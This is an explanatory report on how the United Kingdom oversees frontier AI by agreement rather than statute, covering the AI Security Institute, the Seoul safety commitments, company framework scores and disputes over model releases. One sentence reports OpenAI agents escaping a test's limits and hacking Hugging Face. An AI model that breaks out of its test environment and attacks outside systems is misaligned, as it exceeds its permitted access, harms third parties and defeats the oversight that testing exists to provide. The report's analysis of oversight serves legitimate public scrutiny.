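# How the United Kingdom oversees frontier AI without a statute: the Seoul commitments, AI Security Institute testing and the delayed bill

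## How Britain came to rely on agreement with AI companies

The United Kingdom has no law aimed at the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. As of early December 2026, the government oversees them largely by agreement. Developers made safety promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the largest developers have let a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), examine models before their public release. Ministers announced a bill on the subject in July 2024 but have not introduced it.

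Officials and companies use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter. A model is the trained program, while a product such as ChatGPT is a system built around one. The term covered OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon by autumn 2026. Governments worry that the models' broad abilities could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of a system they are running.

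### Promises and duties

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes in public or agrees with a government. A company that breaks one may damage its reputation and lose some goodwill among ministers, but no regulator can fine it for doing so. A statutory duty comes from an Act of Parliament. It applies to all companies within the Act's scope, whether or not they agree to it, and a regulator or a court can enforce it.

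A voluntary agreement and a legal duty look much alike until a company declines to act. This happened in 2026 with pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 1 September Anthropic launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI first, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. Anthropic broke no British law by doing so, and there was no penalty to apply. AISI could ask for the model, and its director explained the position in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair.

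By comparison, the Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to check their users' ages. If a site refuses, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2026).

### From the white paper to the institute

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper (a formal statement of policy) on AI regulation. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, within their own fields. The medicines regulator, for example, would look at AI in medical devices, and the financial regulator at AI in banking. Ministers proposed no new regulator or AI act, arguing that passing rigid legislation early would hold back innovation.

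Dividing oversight by sector is reasonable for a tool with one use. But the same general-purpose model may be used in hospitals, banks and schools, and under the white paper none of their regulators was responsible for the model itself.

The government responded to that gap by building expertise. In 2023 it set up a Frontier AI Taskforce and, on 1 and 2 November, hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, a group of governments and leading developers backed a statement that governments should take part in testing new models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The statement was not binding, but it established the form British oversight has taken since, in which the state tests models that companies choose to hand over.

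AISI, then named the AI Safety Institute, took over from the taskforce that month. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave two main reasons for creating it. First, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody outside could verify the results. Second, some tests need very sensitive knowledge, such as knowledge of weapons, that only governments hold. The institute would evaluate AI systems, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and researchers, who would share it voluntarily. Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

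Ministers also stated in writing that the institute "is not a regulator", would not determine government regulation and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It would not declare a system safe either, because an evaluation can miss some of what a model can do. A developer could therefore release a model even after the institute told it that the model had a serious flaw.

The UK government intended testing by agreement to come before rules. In the founding paper, it called a better understanding of risks "the first step", which would then inform the regulatory framework. Three years later AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, by DSIT's count, and the framework for their developers still consists of agreements. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Sunak defended the institute by saying that companies "can't be left to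 mark their own homework". That is a good argument for having an institute, but it also supports stronger oversight than Sunak created, since AISI can test only what companies choose to give it.

The British and South Korean governments co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, a group of AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about assessing and limiting severe risks. Labour won the general election that July and announced its bill within weeks.

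### A new name and a narrower remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The government's accompanying release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the institute would now concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

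Kyle said that the work of the institute "won't change". That was fair on security, since weapons and cybercrime had been on the list from the start. But the 2023 paper had also made societal impacts one of four priorities for early evaluations, and the UK government had included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy under that heading. Part of that was dropped in 2025. The remaining work was closer to that of the intelligence and security agencies. It was also arguably easier for companies to accept, because a developer gains more from free expert help in finding out whether its model can assist a bomb-maker than from a government's opinion on whether the model is biased.

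In the same release, the UK government announced a different sort of agreement with Anthropic, on using its AI in public services and scientific research, and said it would seek similar deals with other leading developers. So Britain was asking the same few companies for investment and technology while also asking them for voluntary early access to their models. Pressing a reluctant company could have put that investment and technology at risk, though this doesn't prove that ministers went easy on anyone.

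### What AISI is in law

AISI is a division of a government department. No Act of Parliament created it or gives it powers of its own, so it cannot demand a model, block a release or impose a fine. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to models, and that only legislation would let it compel them to share. The institute gets access through agreements, which DSIT says it has secured with the major frontier developers.

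AISI belonged to DSIT from its founding. In July 2026 the government of Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, broke up DSIT and shared out its functions. According to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, first published on 22 July, responsibility for AISI and AI strategy moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Online safety goes to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

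The page on the institute's website carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which AISI posted on 30 November, still describes the institute as part of DSIT. The fact sheet is the better guide to where responsibility lies. The move brings AISI closer to the Prime Minister, which may make others in government more likely to listen to it, but it gives the institute no new powers over companies.

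AISI is well funded for a body without powers. DSIT reported £240 million of continued investment in it, within a research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. In mid-2026, AISI gave a slightly higher figure of £66 million per financial year, along with priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. The increase in annual funding depends on the period over which the Treasury spreads this money.

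Officially, AISI has over 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams. The nearest American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times.

AISI's money and skill do give it some influence. Companies receive the results of its tests and often act on them. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, told The New York Times that developers try to fix what his team finds and report back. This help gives developers a reason to cooperate, but only as long as they think it is worth the trouble.

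### Testing other countries' technology

Most of the leading developers are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google bought the company in 2014 and it belongs to Google's Californian parent, Alphabet. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) lists DeepMind's headquarters and the London offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the country's strengths, while The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as having no major AI developer. The first description is more useful when considering jobs and talent, but the second is closer to the truth about oversight, because the companies that decide when to release a frontier model, and who sees it first, answer to owners and a government elsewhere.

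The imbalance extends to hardware. The five hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, are based in the United States and control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Parliament can set conditions on any company that offers a service in the United Kingdom, including foreign ones, and the Online Safety Act applies to American platforms on that basis. But Britain has less leverage than the United States or the European Union, because a developer unhappy with British rules could delay a product there at a modest cost, more easily than it could give up either of those markets. Ministers also have to consider the American government. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, Britain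 had no legal right of access that it could invoke in response. The following month, after AISI had regained access, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told reporters that anyone who relies on "someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is, according to The Indian Express.

### The law that already applies

AI companies do have legal duties in Britain. Data protection law governs how they collect and use personal information, including any in the text they use to train models, and the data protection regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The Online Safety Act requires social media platforms and search services to deal with illegal content and to protect children. Competition law forbids cartels and the abuse of a dominant position, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide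 turnover.

Each of these laws regulates something other than the danger a model poses. Suppose a developer finds its new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. Data protection law would have little relevance if the developer had handled personal data properly. Competition law deals with market power, and a small company's model could be just as dangerous. The Online Safety Act covers content on certain services, and even there it has not fitted AI closely. DSIT reported in July 2026 that the government was still bringing forward measures to make sure chatbots comply. Criminal law would apply to the person who made the pathogen. No British regulator could require the developer to test for the capability before release, report it, or hold the model back.

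An exchange in the House of Commons on 20 May 2026 illustrated this gap between harmful outputs and dangerous models. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, said that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images, and she asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, the minister answered that existing law had made a number of those instances illegal and that the government would enforce it. His answer was reasonable for images that already existed, but a law against an output takes effect only after someone has produced it, which is late for a pathogen or a major cyberattack.

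In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about such incidents in a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what reporting requirements covered them, and whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient or was thinking about statutory ones.

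## What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, are about a thousand words long. The British and South Korean governments published them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit, with the names of 16 companies that had agreed to them. The full text is in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

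Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks, where it sets limits and what it does when a model reaches them. The deadline was the next AI summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks of this kind, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes as the inspiration for the commitments. The UK government had also recommended the approach before Seoul. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were not in place.

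### The opening list of good practices

A list of eight good practices precedes the numbered commitments. One is red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside a company try to make a model do something dangerous. The companies also promised to invest in protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and disloyal staff, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. They promised to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, to publish what their models can and cannot do, and to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. The remaining items are information sharing, research on risks to society, and building AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges".

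Many of the leading companies had already made similar promises to the White House in July 2023. The Seoul list also sets no minimum for how much a company must do, so a company that promises to "work toward" information sharing or "invest in" cybersecurity keeps its word by making some effort.

### The eight commitments

The numbered commitments come under three outcomes: managing risk, accountability and transparency.

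| Outcome | Commitment | Operative verb | What each company promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | I | Assess | Assess the risks of its frontier models across their life, including before deployment |
| Managing risk | II | Set out | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and check how close each model is |
| Managing risk | III | Articulate | Describe how it will choose and apply measures to keep risks within the thresholds |
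| Managing risk | IV | Set out | Describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and hold the model back if nothing can reduce the risk enough |
| Managing risk | V | Invest | Keep improving its ability to do all of the above |
| Accountability | VI | Adhere | Keep commitments I to V, and give staff the roles and resources to do so |
| Transparency | VII | Provide | Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, with exceptions |
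| Transparency | VIII | Explain | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework, "if at all" |

Under commitment I, companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". This qualifier matters because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, expressed regret that the text did not address internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model in its own work. The phrase "across the AI lifecycle" is arguably broad enough to include internal use, but the text does not define "deploy", so companies can read the commitment more narrowly.

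The other commitments depend on the thresholds in commitment II. Companies have to explain how they chose them and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. A footnote allows them to define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or some other factor. One company could set its limit at a model that gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, and another could set its limit at an estimated probability of mass casualties. Both would comply, but it would be hard to tell which was stricter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, and that this lets a company justify its own speed of release while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'.

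The footnote ends with a requirement that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it does not specify who should be able to do so. British officials had previously recommended a stricter standard, with thresholds precise enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had met one, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025). Early frameworks fell short of that standard. Pistillo, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's framework, which observers could reasonably interpret differently.

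On the second day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Companies continued to write their own thresholds, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) found that nobody had yet published a single authoritative set.

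Commitments III and V are less contentious. A company has to describe its mitigations, such as changing a model's behaviour or tightening security around its weights. It also has to take account of new standards and research and monitor whether its mitigations work.

In Commitment VI, the only one under the heading of accountability, companies promised to assign internal roles and "sufficient resources" but did not promise to answer to anyone outside. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several systems of AI governance, notes that no forum requires laboratories to justify their safety decisions.

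Commitment VII promises transparency but lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The exception for risk is necessary, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one. The commercial exception is harder to police, because the company judges what is disproportionate and outsiders cannot see what it left out. The commitment says companies should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

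That phrase occurs four times in the text. One use qualifies risk assessment before and during training. The other three qualify whether a company considers external evaluations, whether its government contributes to its thresholds, and whether anyone outside the company sees the confidential detail. Some flexibility made sense for a group that included both OpenAI and much smaller developers, but a company could decide that no outside involvement was appropriate on any of these three points and still claim to have met the commitments. Under commitment VIII, it would only have to explain that outsiders were not involved.

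### The promise not to develop or deploy

Most of the promises result in a document, but the last sentence of commitment IV governs the companies' conduct. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitment makes no exception for a company whose competitors are moving faster or which would lose money by waiting. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that ensures emergency prevention takes precedence over commercial pressure.

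"Ensures" is too strong, because the company controls every part of the condition, starting with the threshold. Thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", which may include the company's home government, but those actors don't have to approve them. Freshfields's summary made this clear by describing the thresholds as the points at which each company would itself consider a risk intolerable. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), was less precise. It said near the start that companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". A reader could mistake that for an objective standard, but the test is whether the risk is below the threshold the company set.

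The company also judges whether its model exceeds the thresholds. Commitment IV allows further development and deployment only if companies "assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where residual risks are those that remain after mitigations. This sentence usually matters more than the dramatic one after it, because under it a company should wait whenever its current safeguards are inadequate, even if better ones may be possible later. But no outside evaluator has to confirm the assessment, and a company about to launch a product has an incentive to judge its safeguards adequate. It is also hard to check afterwards whether companies kept their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve developers and attributed this difficulty to vague commitments.

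A company that breaks the promise faces no automatic consequence. The text uses "breach" to mean a model crossing a threshold, and it sets out no procedure for a company that releases such a model anyway. The company does not have to notify a government, no body investigates, and there is no mechanism for removing it from the list of signatories. Some of the commitments' supporters saw this limit at the time. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added in the government's announcement that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called the commitments a foundation for domestic regulation.

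A company can also move its threshold. Under the introductory paragraph, approaches "may evolve", as long as companies publish the changes and their reasons. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. A new version may be stricter, but nothing in the Seoul text prevents a company from loosening a threshold just as a model approaches it.

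### Governments and the AI Security Institute

The companies did not promise at Seoul to give AISI their models before release. AISI does not appear in the text under its present or former name, and the British government appears only as one of the two governments announcing the list of companies.

Commitment I comes closest to a testing duty. Under it, companies should consider the results of evaluations "as appropriate", including any by independent evaluators, their home governments "and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A footnote defines a home government as that of the country where a company is headquartered. Eleven of the eventual 20 signatories are headquartered in the United States and none in Britain. London-based Google DeepMind is a partial exception because the government's announcement lists "Google / Google DeepMind", but the commitments list only Google.

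The Seoul text, which Britain helped to announce, gives the US government most of the role it names for governments. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can take part if a company invites it or if the company's own government considers it appropriate. Developers that withheld models from AISI in September 2026, including Anthropic with Mythos 5.1, did not break any promise in the text.

Four major developers made the promise on testing at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given AISI the access they had agreed to. The Seoul text, published about a month later, did not include the promise. Companies from China and the United Arab Emirates would probably have been reluctant to accept a duty to hand models to a British agency, but that does not explain why the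 American developers could not have made the promise separately. When Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Who signed and what has changed

The original American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other original signatories were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

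On Friday 7 February 2025, the UK government added the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025). Signatories were due to publish a framework by the Paris summit, which began the following Monday. The government's log of changes mentions only the added names and no later deadline, so the four apparently had only the weekend to publish theirs. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

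The most notable companies missing from the list are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Moonshot, all of them Chinese. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among the signatories, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) also lists Baidu and Huawei. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the language similar to that of the Seoul commitments, with promises on red-teaming and transparency. Britain has even less of a role in this Chinese industry initiative than it has under the Seoul text.

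As of June 2026, the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no update after the four additions. The European Union and California have since required similar frameworks by law, while governments and charities have continued to collect separate voluntary pledges. Leading developers endorsed two commitments at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). TIME reported that these emphasised sharing data on how people use AI and made no overt mention of earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on risk. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December 2026) described ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development", which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting with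 King Charles III. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments.

### When a model nears a biological threshold

Suppose a Californian signatory has set a threshold in its framework that a model must not give a biology graduate the help they would need to make a dangerous virus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a defined capability, the company takes steps it chose in advance.

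Halfway through training, the company tests the model's knowledge of virology. It considers testing appropriate at this stage, but another signatory might have waited until just before release. The model gives better advice than its predecessor but still makes mistakes on the hardest laboratory steps. Under commitment II, the company has to monitor how close the model is to the threshold, but it does not have to tell any government that the model is getting closer.

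By the end of training, the model has mostly stopped making these mistakes and would cross the threshold without safeguards. The company applies the measures it described under commitment III. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that blocks detailed answers about pathogens, and limits the number of staff who can access the weights. Commitment I then requires an assessment before deployment, in which the company should consider how well these measures work. It could ask AISI, CAISI or a private evaluator to attack the filter, or decide that its own tests are enough.

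Most of the company's biologists conclude that the filter lowers the risk enough, but two disagree. Under commitment VI, the company should have made someone responsible for settling this, though that person could be the executive in charge of the launch. If the company accepts the majority's view, it can release the model under commitment IV. Otherwise, it has to hold the model back while it tries stronger safeguards, and if none of those work, it must not deploy the model or develop it further.

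If the company releases the model, it has to publish an account of how it carried out the commitments. It may leave out the questions that drew the most useful laboratory advice from the model, but it should share them, as appropriate, with trusted actors such as the American government. If nobody outside the company tested the model or took any other part in the assessment, a sentence saying so would satisfy commitment VIII.

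Management could also have avoided the argument between the biologists by rewriting the threshold to refer to a person with no scientific training, because the model could not yet help such a person enough to meet it. The company would have had to explain the change publicly, but the commitments include no notice period, so it could have published the new threshold, its reasons and the model on the same day.

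## Whether the signatories kept their promises

### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and still twelve in December. The twelve are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

At least one signatory, xAI, was late to complete its safety framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI had only a draft until August 2025, and the final version dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities.

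The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test in February 2025. It checked whether the original 16 signatories had met every part of their commitments and found that most, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not.

Counts of the companies with no framework range from six to eight. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. It treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight of the twenty signatories, which matches METR's list if the IBM and Samsung documents are not counted as frameworks. Eight is the better figure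 because the companies promised a framework for severe risks, not a general statement about responsible AI.

These counts are the latest available and date from between December 2025 and the first half of 2026. The paper on China came out in June 2026 but used METR's list from the previous December. SaferAI, the research organisation behind the study that covers xAI's draft, still named the same six companies in a revision it made after February 2026. A signatory that missed the deadline may have published since then, but it would have been more than a year late.

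The eight signatories without a framework include all three Chinese companies. That is consistent with wider practice in China, where the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen developers it surveyed had published results of risk evaluations. All the American signatories except IBM and Inflection AI have a framework, so most of the developers that British ministers worry about have one.

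### How much the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. SaferAI's researchers scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers working out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and how it can tell when it is near that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

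The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. A score of 25% meant that the company had partly addressed the point with few details, and 50% meant that it had given decent information with important gaps. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it is willing to accept from each type of danger, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. The researchers gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Two of them did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The researchers then combined the scores, weighting each criterion by its importance.

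| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
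| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best existing practice combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that matches the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion. The researchers call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension, with ten of the twelve companies scoring below 22% on it. The median for risk identification is one percentage point lower than the median for risk analysis, but even the imaginary company would score only 39% on risk analysis.

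Risk analysis is also the dimension closest to the central promise at Seoul, which was to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any condition that an outsider could measure.

The researchers caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents, while AI developers are trying to plan for capabilities that no model has yet. This is a good defence of the low scores for risk analysis, because nobody has an established way to estimate the probability that a model will help cause a pandemic.

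The need for new science is a weaker defence of the scores for governance, because a company can appoint a senior executive responsible for risk, or have internal auditors check whether staff follow the framework, without it. Only Anthropic described such an executive in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The combined score of 54% also shows that companies could do much better by copying each other.

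The scores measure documents and not behaviour, so a company could score well by writing a detailed framework and ignoring it, while a careful company with a brief framework would score badly. The ranking also depends on what evidence the assessor considers. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also looked beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

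The Seoul text sets no minimum standard for most of what a framework must contain, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Cohere could score 8% and still argue that it had done what it said it would.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

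Google explained that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. Days earlier, according to TIME, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published the model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with results of specific evaluations, which showed that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them, and Google would not tell journalists whether AISI was among them.

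On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. News reports said 60 parliamentarians had signed, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63: 14 MPs, 22 members of the House of Lords and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, was among them. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to disclose which outside bodies test each model and when.

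Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that AISI and others rigorously checked its models. It then gave TIME the details it had previously withheld. The outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and AISI had received the model only after its release.

Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is considered. Commitment I required it to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did. It had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving AISI the model late did not breach the Seoul text. Commitment VII requires public transparency but sets no deadline, so the delay of several weeks is hard to call a violation.

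The letter relied mainly on commitment VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks. The critics have a better case here. Google refused to say whether AISI had tested the model and gave a clear answer only in August, five months after the release. Google could respond that the commitment covers only a general explanation of its process, not a list of testers for each model. The wording permits that reading, but the public would then know very little about any particular model.

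The "experimental" label is the least convincing part of Google's defence. The Seoul text does not define deployment, but a product open to hundreds of millions of people carries the risks of a deployed product, whatever the company calls it. If companies can delay a safety report by calling a product experimental, they will tend to publish the report after users most need it.

Other companies also published safety reports that were brief or late, or published none. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool in February 2025. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 by late August,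 although its own framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy included a commitment to pause development of a model if the company's safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, from February 2026.

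The earlier policy had influenced what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the policy's thresholds, so it launched the model with stronger protection against theft of the weights and attempts to get round its safeguards.

Anthropic justified the change by pointing to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers held back but nobody gains by doing so alone. If one developer pauses, its competitors can carry on, and the world may face much the same danger with a less careful company in the lead. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

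This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could equally have made it in May 2024, when it made its promise at Seoul. A joint promise can address a collective action problem if each company trusts the others to hold back too. The Seoul commitments gave companies little reason for that trust, since nobody would verify compliance or penalise a company that failed to hold back. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports binding rules on all developers more strongly than it supports releasing one developer from its promise.

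METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. He worried that without a clear line at which a company must stop, risk could rise gradually and no single step would seem large enough to justify stopping.

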